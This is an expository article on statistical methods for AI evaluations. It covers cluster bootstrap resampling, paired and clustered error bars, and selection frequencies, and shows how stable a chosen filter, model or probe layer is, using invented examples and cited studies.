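# Clustered resampling and the stability of selected options in AI evaluation studies

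## Choosing an option from evaluation scores

To evaluate an AI system, researchers give a language model, or a tool built around one, a set of test cases and score its outputs. Many evaluation studies end in a choice. For example, a company deploys the model with the fewest unsafe answers, or a research team installs the filter with the fewest mistakes. That choice depends partly on which cases were in the test, and another set of cases of the same kind might have led to a different choice. Analysts usually measure this effect by resampling. They draw many artificial datasets from the real one, repeat the comparison or the choice on each, and count how often the result changes. When test cases come in related groups, such as six wordings of one question, analysts draw whole groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap.

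### The score table and the selection rule

The data for choosing an option fit in one table. Each row is an item, meaning a scored test case such as a prompt or task. Each column is an option, meaning one of the candidates being compared. Each cell holds an option's score on an item, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. An extra column gives each item's cluster, a group of items whose results tend to move together, for example because they paraphrase one request or ask about the same passage. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) treats public leaderboards as a grid like this, with tasks as rows and models as columns. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that stores the same information in long form, with one line per item and model pair.

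In this invented example, two content filters classify six messages, which consist of three requests worded two ways each. A 1 marks a correct decision.

| Item | Cluster | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | P | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Q | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Q | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | R | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | R | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 0.67 |

A selection rule is any procedure that takes the table and returns one option. The most common rule picks the option with the highest column average, which here is filter A. Miller (2024) criticized a "highest number is best" mentality in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, in which authors print the top result in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead exceeds the noise. Two years later, Chandrahas still calls this the dominant practice.

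Different selection rules can pick different options from the same table of scores. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) scored content moderators on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, Gemma-2-9B had the best macro-F1, which weights performance on harmful and harmless content equally, but it wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless items. A buyer who wanted the fewest false alarms would choose OLMo-2-7B, which wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. A study therefore has to state its selection rule before anyone can assess whether its choice is stable.

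Studies that publish only each option's average score leave out most of their data. When Chandrahas re-examined a published comparison of nine models, no item-level results were public, so the re-analysis had to use made-up item-level scores that matched the reported averages. It therefore could not account for some questions being harder for every model.

### Four choices in safety work

Safety researchers use such tables to make several kinds of choice, including which content filter to use and which model to give a protective job. For example, *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests how well language models defend against AI-written social engineering in live conversation, and anyone choosing one to deploy will compare their scores.

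Choosing a probe layer also means choosing among options by their scores. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to estimate, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers can attach a probe at any layer, so for a model with 34 layers there are 34 options. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models and reported the best layer by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly picked deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly picked honest one.

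A probe or filter usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The usual rule is to set a maximum false-alarm rate on harmless items and take the lowest threshold that stays within it. The detection rate can depend heavily on that maximum. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 18.9% at 1%. On a set of 500 harmless items, those two limits differ by five false alarms, so a few unusual items can change the threshold substantially.

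### Why another set of items can give another choice

Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Each column average is then the option's true average plus random error from which questions were drawn. For an option that truly succeeds 80% of the time, the average over 500 independent questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so an option that is truly one point worse than its rival can easily score higher. Having dozens of options in the table makes it more likely that one of them ranks high by luck.

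The supposition is an idealisation, because people write benchmark questions rather than sampling them at random. *Beyond Detection* warns that its intervals describe variation across its own constructed scenarios and are not guarantees about deployment. The supposition also covers only new items of the same kind. Kumar's probes were nearly perfect on clean data, but those for the largest model fell to chance level when the answers were in another style, such as pirate talk. Resampling the clean data would not have revealed this drop.

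Within these limits, it helps to keep three questions apart.

Whether one option is better than another depends on the gap between their columns of scores. *OSGuard* (2026) compares guardrail models for agents that operate a computer. In accuracy, it puts Gemini 3 Pro Preview above GPT 5.1 by 16.6 ± 5.9 points, and GPT 5.1 above Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.1 ± 6.2 points. The data separate Gemini from GPT 5.1 but don't settle the order of GPT 5.1 and Claude.

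Whether a fresh set of items would lead to the same choice depends on every option, since any of them might overtake the leader. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they recover the structure of a prompt, using at most 22 prompts per model. On resampling, each of the top two kept its place 68% of the time, while the worst kept its place 99% of the time. The data are therefore much better for choosing which model to avoid than which to use. The choice was more stable with the 899 items of *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), where the top model stayed first in 94% of random half-size samples.

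Comparing the options does not show how well the chosen one will perform on new items, because a filter can outperform all the others and still be too poor to deploy.

The selected option can vary widely under resampling even when the reported one scores well. For Kumar's 34-layer model, the best layer ranged from 1 to 32 under resampling, yet the probe at the reported layer had an AUROC of 0.998. The resampling searched all layers, whereas the reported choice skipped the first 30%. The choice of layer was close to arbitrary, and it hardly mattered on data of that kind. Some choices affect performance more than others. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), taking the best random seed instead of the median one raised the AUROC by 0.011 on average, while taking the best architecture instead of a simple linear probe raised it by 0.109.

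### The bootstrap, item by item

If researchers could draw a thousand new tests from the population, they could simply watch how often the choice changed. They have one test. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed letting the observed data stand in for the population. For a score table the procedure runs as follows:

1. Treat the n observed rows as the whole population, with probability 1/n on each.
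2. Draw n rows at random with replacement. Some rows turn up two or three times and others not at all. The result is a resample.
3. Recompute on the resample whatever the study reports: an average, a gap between two columns, or the name of the winning option.
4. Repeat the drawing and recomputing many times, often 10,000, and take the spread of the results as an estimate of how much the reported quantity would vary across real new tests.

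Replacement is essential. Drawing n rows without it would return the original table every time.

Efron's first example was the average x̄ of scores of 0 and 1, for which the bootstrap variance is x̄(1 − x̄)/n, the same as the textbook formula. For this reason, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. The name of the winning option is very different from a plain average, and the ordinary bootstrap can fail for it when options tie. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer rows than the table holds.

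The analyst draws whole rows, so every option is scored on the same resampled items. Sarkar does this explicitly, scoring all models on one draw of prompts before re-ranking them. Drawing separately for each column would ignore the fact that some items are hard for every option.

The invented table is small enough to calculate exactly how often each filter wins. Of the 46,656 possible ways to draw six rows in order, filter A wins in 62%, filter B wins in 19%, and the two tie in the rest.

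### The bootstrap with clusters

Rows 1 and 2 are one request in two wordings, and filter B presumably failed on both for the same reason, but the item form treats all six rows as separate evidence. In the cluster form, the analyst draws as many cluster labels as there are clusters, with replacement, and includes all the rows of a cluster each time its label is drawn. The recomputing and repeating stay the same. For the invented table, there are 27 possible draws of three labels. Filter A wins in 16 (59%), filter B wins in 7 (26%), and they tie in 4. The averages are unchanged, but the case for filter A looks weaker because its lead comes almost entirely from one request.

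Safety studies use this procedure with fairly small numbers of clusters. *Beyond Detection* draws from 20 families of scenarios, keeps every variant of each family drawn, and uses the same draws for all models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, puts 30 questions on self-interest to a model in six paraphrases each, and resamples the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases. If the recomputing step fits a statistical model that uses the cluster labels, a cluster drawn twice must count as two clusters, so *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives each draw a new label.

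The procedure has theoretical support. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, found that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent variance estimates, which approach the right value as the data grow, under both of the models of clustered data that they compared. The residual bootstrap, a rival method, did so under only one. These results apply to large amounts of data, so they don't guarantee accurate estimates with only twenty clusters.

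The analyst still has to choose the evaluation unit, which the procedure treats as an independent draw and resamples whole. VUMC's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* discusses repeated measurements on patients within hospitals, and says the analyst can ignore a level that probably induces no correlation. In an AI evaluation, the levels might be answers, paraphrases, requests and source datasets. The choice of unit can have only a modest effect. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) resampled the same data as 1,200 separate pairs and as 200 clusters. Resampling by cluster widened the intervals by 11 to 27% but left the ranking unchanged.

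### Correlation, splits and the winner's curse

The effect of clustering depends on the intracluster correlation, which measures how similar results within a cluster are. At 0, paraphrases of a request are as informative as unrelated items, and at 1, a whole cluster is only as informative as a single item. Real paraphrases tend to lie in between. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on requests written in five forms each. If the forms had failed independently, 26 to 58% of requests would have drawn an unsafe answer in at least one form, but the observed range was 12 to 28%. Near-duplicates therefore add little evidence beyond the first, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out, and counting each one in full overstates the sample size.

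A single-split result is a choice, and usually its score, based on one division of the data or one fixed test set. Held-out data are items used only to score the choice. A study can have both. For each of five models, *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) selected a probe's layer and settings by cross-validation, then scored the selected probe on 152 separate code samples. Those samples give a fair estimate of the probe's performance on similar code, but they cannot show whether another training set would have led to the same layer.

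The winner's curse is the tendency of the best observed score to overstate the chosen option's true performance. Xu and colleagues explain that each column average may be unbiased, but that choosing the highest one selects for luck as well as ability.

### Four views of what to report

Researchers disagree about what a study should report with the option it selects. Some recommend a paired error bar, which is the average of the per-item differences between two options, with an interval that accounts for clusters. Miller recommends this whenever two models answer the same questions, using a clustered standard error if the questions come in groups.

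Another approach is to report an option's selection frequency, the share of resamples in which it is chosen. In a 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software engineering test, two models tied for first. Xu and colleagues gave them a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first again, and gave the next model a 26.4% chance of coming first.

A third view is that a study should name every option that could be the best. The strict version is a confidence set, built to contain the truly best option with a stated probability. Some studies use looser groupings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) notes that a bootstrap-based rank is often shared by a set of statistically indistinguishable models. In their snapshot of 173 models, Xu and colleagues place 13 in the leading group.

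The remaining view is that a study should choose an option using one dataset and report its score from another. Kaplan picked two of seven behavioural dimensions because they had shifted most clearly in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for both and reported only the results on those questions.

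## Comparing two options with a paired, clustered error bar

An analyst can use the paired error bar that Miller recommends to tell whether one filter is better than another, by how much, and how far to trust the gap. The result is in score points, so a reader can also judge whether the gap is big enough to matter.

Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Counting wins would select Dreadnought, even though the 95% intervals for both of its leads include zero. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

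### Why pairing shrinks the error

Write a for option A's score on an item, b for option B's score, and d = a − b for the paired difference. With n independent items, the variance of the average difference d̄ is

Var(d̄) = [Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)] / n

and the standard error is its square root. An analyst who treats the two columns as separate tests leaves out the covariance term. That would be right if each option had faced different items. When both face the same items, the covariance is usually positive, because some items are hard for every option. A test that happens to contain many hard items then lowers both averages together and barely moves the gap.

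If both columns have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the formula becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. This reduction requires item-level scores but no extra test items, which is why Miller calls it "free".

For scores of 0 and 1, d is zero wherever the options agree, so all the information about the gap is in the disagreements. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the variance of d as

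Var(d) = q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²

where q_A is the share of items that only A gets right and q_B the share that only B gets right. Wang also shows that the bootstrap and the sign test, an older method that looks only at which option wins each disagreement, give nearly the same answer as this formula when the gap is small.

Even on a large test, there may be few questions that only one of two models gets right. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Only one model was right on 544 of them, gemma on 295 and Llama on 249, which gives gemma a lead of 0.46 percentage points. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between equally good models, was 0.049 by one standard test and 0.054 by another. With a strict cutoff of 0.05, whether the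 lead counts as statistically significant therefore depends on which test is used.

Across 40 comparisons of open models, Kotawala found that an unpaired test would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is in fact paired. For a test at the 5% level that should detect a true gap of δ 80% of the time, it is

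n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correlation between models is 0.5. That calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730. Either way, a test of a few hundred questions would often miss a gap of this size.

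Pairing can also remove some errors unrelated to which items were sampled. Kaplan compares a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, using another AI model as the judge. If the judge has the same biases both times, they cancel in the difference, unless the change in behaviour is entirely of a kind the judge misses. Kaplan checks the method by comparing two samples of answers from an unchanged model and finds no difference, as expected.

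### Adding the clusters

All of this treats the items as independent. For clustered items, Miller's standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) ]² )

where d_ic is the difference on item i of cluster c. The analyst adds up the deviations from the average gap within each cluster, squares each total, and sums the squares. If the deviations in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they share a sign, they accumulate before the squaring and the error grows.

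The size of the effect is easy to derive when every cluster has m items. Suppose each difference has variance σ², and any two differences in the same cluster have correlation ICC, the intracluster correlation. The sum over a cluster then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The expression in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. A tiny correlation can matter if the clusters are large. An ICC of 0.05 nearly doubles the variance when there are 20 items per cluster, and an ICC of 0.001 has almost the same effect when there are 859.

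Miller measured how much clustering increases the standard errors of real models' average scores. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has ten translations of each problem, the ratio was 1.88, corresponding to an ICC of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. Analysts therefore can't apply one standard correction to every test.

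Those ratios describe single averages, but the error bar for a comparison depends on the ICC of the differences, which can be very different. Suppose one family of prompts is equally hard for both filters. Both score low on it, which raises the ICC of each filter's scores but leaves the difference between the filters unchanged. In another test, A's whole advantage might come from a single family, which would give the differences a high ICC even if neither filter's scores looked unusual. Using the ICC of each filter's scores would overstate the uncertainty in the first test and could understate it in the second.

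The same problem can arise in regression software. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends a model in which each score is the sum of an option effect, a cluster effect, an item effect and random noise. The cluster effect is the same for every option, so it cancels when one option's score is subtracted from another's. This leaves, in effect, the ordinary paired error, although the paper presents Miller's clustered formula for differences as a special case of the approach. In the paper's test on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects, the model gave a standard error of 1.30 points for a difference, against 1.28 from the paired formula without clusters. To capture an advantage that varies from cluster to cluster, the model would need a separate effect for each combination of option and cluster.

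### Ten scenario families

In this invented example, filters A and B each judge 200 prompts, 20 from each of ten scenario families. A's net advantage in each family, counted in prompts, is

6, 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1

and the filters agree on everything else. A alone is right on 15 prompts and B alone on 3, so A is ahead by 12 prompts in 200, or 6 points.

If we treat prompts as independent, with q_A = 0.075 and q_B = 0.015, the variance of d is 0.090 − 0.0036 = 0.0864, and the standard error is √(0.0864/200), or about 2.1 points. The gap is 2.9 times its standard error. This ratio is the z-score, and analysts conventionally call a gap significant if its z-score is above 1.96.

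The average advantage is 1.2 prompts per family. Subtracting it from each family's advantage leaves deviations of 4.8, 3.8 and 2.8, then −1.2 four times and −2.2 three times. Their squares add up to 65.6, so Miller's formula, which treats families as independent, gives a standard error of √65.6/200, or 4.05 points. This tends to be too small because the formula doesn't correct for having only ten clusters. Multiplying by √(10/9), a common partial remedy, raises it to 4.3 points. The gap is now only 1.4 standard errors. An analyst should compare this ratio with a t distribution on 9 degrees of freedom, because the error was estimated from only ten numbers. The two-sided p-value is about 0.19.

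To see what pairing contributes, suppose that A is right on 86% of the prompts and B on 80%. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.70, and the three possible analyses look like this:

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, by prompt | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Paired, by prompt | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Paired, by family | 4.3 | 1.4 |

Pairing the options but ignoring the clusters gives the narrowest error bar of the three analyses. That precision is the least justified because A's lead comes entirely from three families, and another sample of ten families might include none like them.

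This test is too small to show whether one filter is better than the other. The clustered 95% interval runs from −3.7 to 15.7 points, so the filters could be equally good, but A could also have a large advantage, and it would still come first in most resamples of whole families. The two paired errors imply a design effect of about 4.2 and an ICC of about 0.17, so the 200 prompts provide about as much information about the gap as 48 independent ones.

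These figures also help with planning the next test. Writing more prompts for the same ten families would hardly help, because the advantage varies so much between families that even an unlimited number of prompts would leave a standard error of about 3.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points, the researchers would need about 40 families of 20 prompts each. Someone planning from the by-prompt error would have concluded that the existing test was already large enough.

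### Noise from items and noise from answers

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Wang therefore splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = item variance + answer variance

Item variance (Wang's "data variance") comes from which questions are in the test. Answer variance ("prediction variance") comes from the randomness of the model's output. Averaging K answers per question divides the answer variance by K but does not change the item variance. Miller calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance of a model's average score by a third, averaging four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

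The error in a paired difference also splits into item noise and answer noise, and here Wang's measurements are more encouraging. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, answer noise was typically larger than item noise. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the item noise. It can't remove the answer noise, because the two models' answers to a question vary independently. Averaging over repeated answers reduces that noise, so pairing and averaging work best together.

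HumanEval has 164 problems. By Wang's figures, an unpaired comparison of models that solve about half of them, with one answer per problem, needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone or averaging several answers per problem alone lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The paired z-score was 1.7 with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. The model was still training between checkpoints, so the second score does not come purely from repeated answers, but it shows how answer noise can hide a real difference.

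Researchers who run a test several times and report the spread of the averages measure only answer noise. Wang gives the example of two models whose answers never change between runs and who score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Rerunning the test would produce a gap of 2 every time, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, does not solve the problem either. In Miller's example, it removes all the answer noise but triples the item noise, because a question that the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right.

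Averaging many answers per question also slightly changes what the evaluation measures. Wang imagines two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every true-or-false question. With enough answers per question, the 1-point gap becomes statistically certain. But if the deployed system took a majority vote over many answers, both models would be right every time. An evaluator should therefore score what the deployed system will produce, whether a single answer or a vote.

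When only average scores are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one answer per item, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly that of a single model's average, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For two models that each solve about 80% of 500 tasks, this is 1.8 points, so a lead needs to be about 3.5 points to be convincing. The rule fits many tests but fails on some, such as multiple-choice tests where the models are close to guessing.

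All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and Wang did not include Miller's correction for clusters. The savings therefore may not carry over to a safety test built from scenario families. In the ten-family example, repeated answers would make each filter's score on each prompt more precise, but would not reduce the large differences between families.

### How many leaderboard gaps hold up

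Kotawala applied paired and clustered standard errors to the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Each model was compared with the next one in the ranking, which gave nine pairs. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if it is at least 2.80 times its standard error, which is a stricter standard than ordinary significance. The threshold is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, which is added so that a true gap of 2.80 standard errors would pass that test 80% of the time.

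Treating questions as independent, four of the nine gaps were unresolved. Three of these also failed an ordinary significance test. The fourth had a p-value of 0.008 and fell just short of the stricter standard. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved gaps rose to six. Five of the nine pairs show why. The last two columns give the number of questions needed to resolve a gap of the observed size:

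| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation between models | Design effect | Questions needed, by item | Questions needed, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 778 | 778 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 31.5 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 6.7 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 13,086 | 24,632 |

The size of a gap is a poor guide to its reliability. The largest of the nine gaps, between ranks 4 and 5, looks very reliable with resampling by item but falls just short of reliable with resampling by subject, because the better model's advantage is concentrated in particular subjects. The 1.73-point gap between ranks 2 and 3 is reliable by either method, because those two models answer so similarly that even a small difference is detectable, and the difference is spread evenly over the subjects.

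An unresolved gap may still not be due to chance. Kotawala's figures imply that the gap between ranks 4 and 5 is about 2.6 clustered standard errors, which is significant by the usual standard. Clustering affects the gap between ranks 5 and 6 more. Its p-value is about 0.00006 when computed by item, but with subjects as clusters the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and no longer significant.

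Fourteen clusters are few, so Kotawala resampled the subjects and found five or six unresolved gaps in 99.9% of the resamples. The count depended more on how the clusters were formed. Splitting each subject in half gave five unresolved gaps, and grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty gave nine. Random groups gave four, the same as no clustering, as expected. The difficulty levels came from the same models' scores, so they are hardly a sample from a population of groups, and the count of nine deserves little weight. Even the count of six is relevant only to readers who want to generalise to other subjects, because the differences between subjects are not sampling error for someone who cares only about these 14.

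### The pair has to come first

Both the interval and the p-value are valid only if the analyst chose the pair before seeing the scores. That assumption is reasonable when a company compares its current filter with one proposed replacement. When a study is used to choose among several options, though, the analyst usually ranks them all by score and then tests the leader against the runner-up or the baseline, so the scores determine the pair.

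Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulated studies. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to about 4%. With six real models on MMLU-Pro, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. Chandrahas used a similar correction for all 36 pairs in the nine-model comparison and found that three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant. Chandrahas calls three an upper limit because a paired analysis would be more sensitive. That holds only if the questions are independent, since clustering could raise the number again.

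A correction has to cover every comparison that could have been reported as the main result, including those with options that were tried and dropped. If filters A and B were the top two of ten candidates, there would be 45 possible pairs, and the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.001. The by-prompt p-value of 0.004 would exceed that threshold even without clustering. The correction also does not remove the winner's curse from the 6-point gap or the interval around it.

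## Repeating the selection in every resample

A paired test takes the two options as given, but in most studies the researchers arrive at them by tuning each candidate, dropping the weak ones, ranking the rest and breaking any ties. Those who favour reporting selection frequencies argue that the analyst should repeat this whole procedure on every resample and count how often each option is selected. The analyst then doesn't have to name a pair in advance, because every resample includes the search for the winner.

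### What to rerun

Suppose a team compares five content filters. It sets each filter's alarm threshold using a 1% limit on false alarms, then picks the filter that catches the most harmful items at its threshold. If an analyst keeps the thresholds fixed and resamples only the final comparison, the choice will usually look more stable than it is, because a new set of harmless items would have changed the thresholds too. To repeat the whole selection, the analyst sets all five thresholds again in each resample before comparing the filters.

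Write T for the score table and s for the selection rule, so that s(T) is the option the study chose. The procedure is then:

1. Write s as code that goes from item scores to one option, including the tuning, the exclusions and the tie-breaking.
2. Draw whole evaluation units with replacement to form a resample T*.
3. Run s on T* from the beginning and record the option it returns.
4. Repeat B times. The selection frequency of option k is f_k = (number of resamples in which s(T*) = k) / B.

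When a selection rule uses cross-validation, the analyst repeatedly trains a probe on part of the data and scores it on the rest. A resample contains some clusters more than once, so copies of the same cluster can end up in both parts, and the rule then scores the probe partly on its own training data. Keeping all copies of a cluster in the same part prevents this.

When the rule uses only stored scores, 10,000 repetitions take little compute. Choosing a probe layer takes more, because a full repetition retrains the probe at every layer. For a model with 34 layers, 1,000 resamples require 34,000 training runs, which is practical for small linear probes but not for large classifiers. Some steps can't be coded, such as a researcher's decision to abandon a filter after reading a few of its outputs. A selection frequency covers only the steps that the analyst repeated, so a study should list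 those steps.

### Ties and the number of resamples

Two options often tie in a resample, especially when the test is small and scores are 0 or 1. If the study has a rule for ties, such as taking the cheaper model, the analyst should apply it in every resample. Otherwise the analyst can report ties separately or give each tied option an equal share of the win. Many programs return whichever tied option comes first in the table, and the analyst should avoid this default. In the six-message example, filter A wins 62% of item resamples outright, but the default would count it as the winner in 81% only because it is in the first column.

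The frequency also has some error from using a limited number of resamples. If f is the frequency that an unlimited number would give, the standard error from using only B of them, known as the Monte Carlo error, is

√( f(1 − f) / B )

This is largest when f is one half. It is then about 11 percentage points with 20 resamples, about 1.6 points with 1,000 and half a point with 10,000. More resamples make the calculation more exact, but they add no clusters to the test and no information about the options.

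### With two options, the frequency restates the paired test

When there are only two options and the rule picks the higher average, the selection frequency follows almost directly from the paired error bar. Option A wins a resample if its average lead there, d̄*, is above zero. Across resamples, d̄* centres on the observed gap d̄, and its spread is approximately the paired standard error, clustered if the analyst drew clusters. If d̄* is also roughly normal, then

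P(A wins) = P(d̄* > 0) ≈ Φ(d̄ / SE) = Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The one-sided p-value, for the question of whether A is better than B, is 1 − Φ(z). The share of resamples that B wins is therefore roughly that p-value.

| Gap ÷ standard error (z) | A's selection frequency | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 0.32 |
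| 1.28 | 90% | 0.20 |
| 1.64 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 1.96 | 97.5% | 0.05 |
| 2.80 | 99.7% | 0.005 |

Selection frequencies are easy to overinterpret. A filter that wins 90% of resamples has a lead that falls short of the significance threshold most journals use. The frequency is also not the probability that the filter is truly better, just as a p-value is not the probability that it isn't.

In the ten-family example, filter A beats filter B in 99.8% of resamples when the analyst draws the 200 prompts one by one, which matches Φ(2.9). When the analyst draws whole families instead, A wins 92.9% of the time, B wins 4.8%, and they tie in 2.2%. In 2.8% of family resamples, B wins because none of the three families in which A is ahead is drawn. In most of B's other wins, only one of the three is drawn, and enough copies of the families in which B is ahead outweigh it.

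For the families, Φ(z) gives 93.1% when the standard error leaves out the correction for having few clusters. That is close to the exact figure, but both are slightly too high, because the bootstrap makes neither of the small-sample corrections used in the t test. The t test's one-sided p-value was nearly 0.10, whereas A fails to win in only 7% of the family resamples.

The frequency also leaves out the size of the gap. A lead of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.03 gives a frequency above 99.9%, while a lead of 10 points with a standard error of 10 gives 84%. A buyer might reasonably care more about the 10-point lead. With two options, the paired error bar provides everything the frequency does, plus the size of the gap. The frequency becomes useful when there are many options or the rule has several steps, because no simple formula gives the standard error of a rule that sets five thresholds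 and then compares five filters.

### From choosing variables to ranking options

Statisticians were counting selections across resamples before anyone applied the idea to language models. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability Selection*, wanted to know which of many variables, such as genes, belong in a statistical model. They repeatedly draw half of the data without replacement, run the selection method on each half, and keep every variable whose selection frequency exceeds a cutoff, typically between 60% and 90%. With p candidate variables, an average of q selected per run and a cutoff π above one half, they show that the expected number of irrelevant variables kept is at most

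q² / [(2π − 1) p]

With 1,000 variables, 20 selected per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the upper bound on the expected number of irrelevant variables selected is 0.5. The bound assumes, among other things, that the method selects all irrelevant variables equally often.

Stability selection's error guarantee has no counterpart when a 90% cutoff is used to pick the best of ten filters. In stability selection, each variable is either relevant or irrelevant, and the method can keep several at once. A comparison of filters picks only one in each resample, and the others are somewhat worse rather than irrelevant.

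In *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*, Peter Hall and Hugh Miller (2009) studied rankings such as those of institutions by performance and genes by influence. They found that the ordinary bootstrap often correctly identifies which ranks an option could plausibly hold, but can get the probabilities of those ranks wrong, notably when options tie. This is partly because ranks are non-smooth functions of the underlying scores, as *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) describes them, so a tiny error can change the order.

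Hall and Miller also found that drawing whole rows could mislead in genetic data, where the things to rank can far outnumber the observations, and that resampling each column separately could work better. AI evaluations usually have hundreds of items and a few options, so the argument for keeping rows intact is stronger there.

### Search leaderboards, and how similar options split the wins

In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) applied the method to two public leaderboards for search systems, one for finding short passages and one for whole documents. They resampled the test queries 1,000 times and re-ranked the systems each time. The top passage system ranked first in 72.7% of resamples, the runner-up in 24.2%, and the third system in 3.1%. The top document system ranked first in 91.2%. Neither top system ranked below third in any resample.

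Craswell and colleagues concluded that the document leaderboard was quite stable and that its top system was not there by luck. However, a conventional test would not separate first place from second on either leaderboard. On the passage leaderboard, the leader must have beaten the runner-up in at least 72.7% of resamples and at most 75.8%, since the runner-up came first in the other 24.2%. By the link to the paired test, its lead was therefore only about 0.6 to 0.7 standard errors. The same reasoning gives 1.4 to 1.5 for the document leaderboard. The data do still rule out that a system from the middle of the table was really the best.

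When there are several options, how often each is selected also depends on which others are in the table. Suppose filter B has a slightly lower average than filter A and beats it in 40% of resamples. If the team adds A′, a lightly edited copy of A with the same average, A and A′ will split A's wins, and each will come first in about 30% of resamples. B still comes first in 40%, so it has the highest selection frequency despite having the lowest average. Craswell and colleagues mention that another system can sometimes come first more often than the official leader, and they treat this as a sign that the leader was lucky. It could also mean that the table contains another option nearly identical to the leader. An analyst can check for this by counting near-identical options as one.

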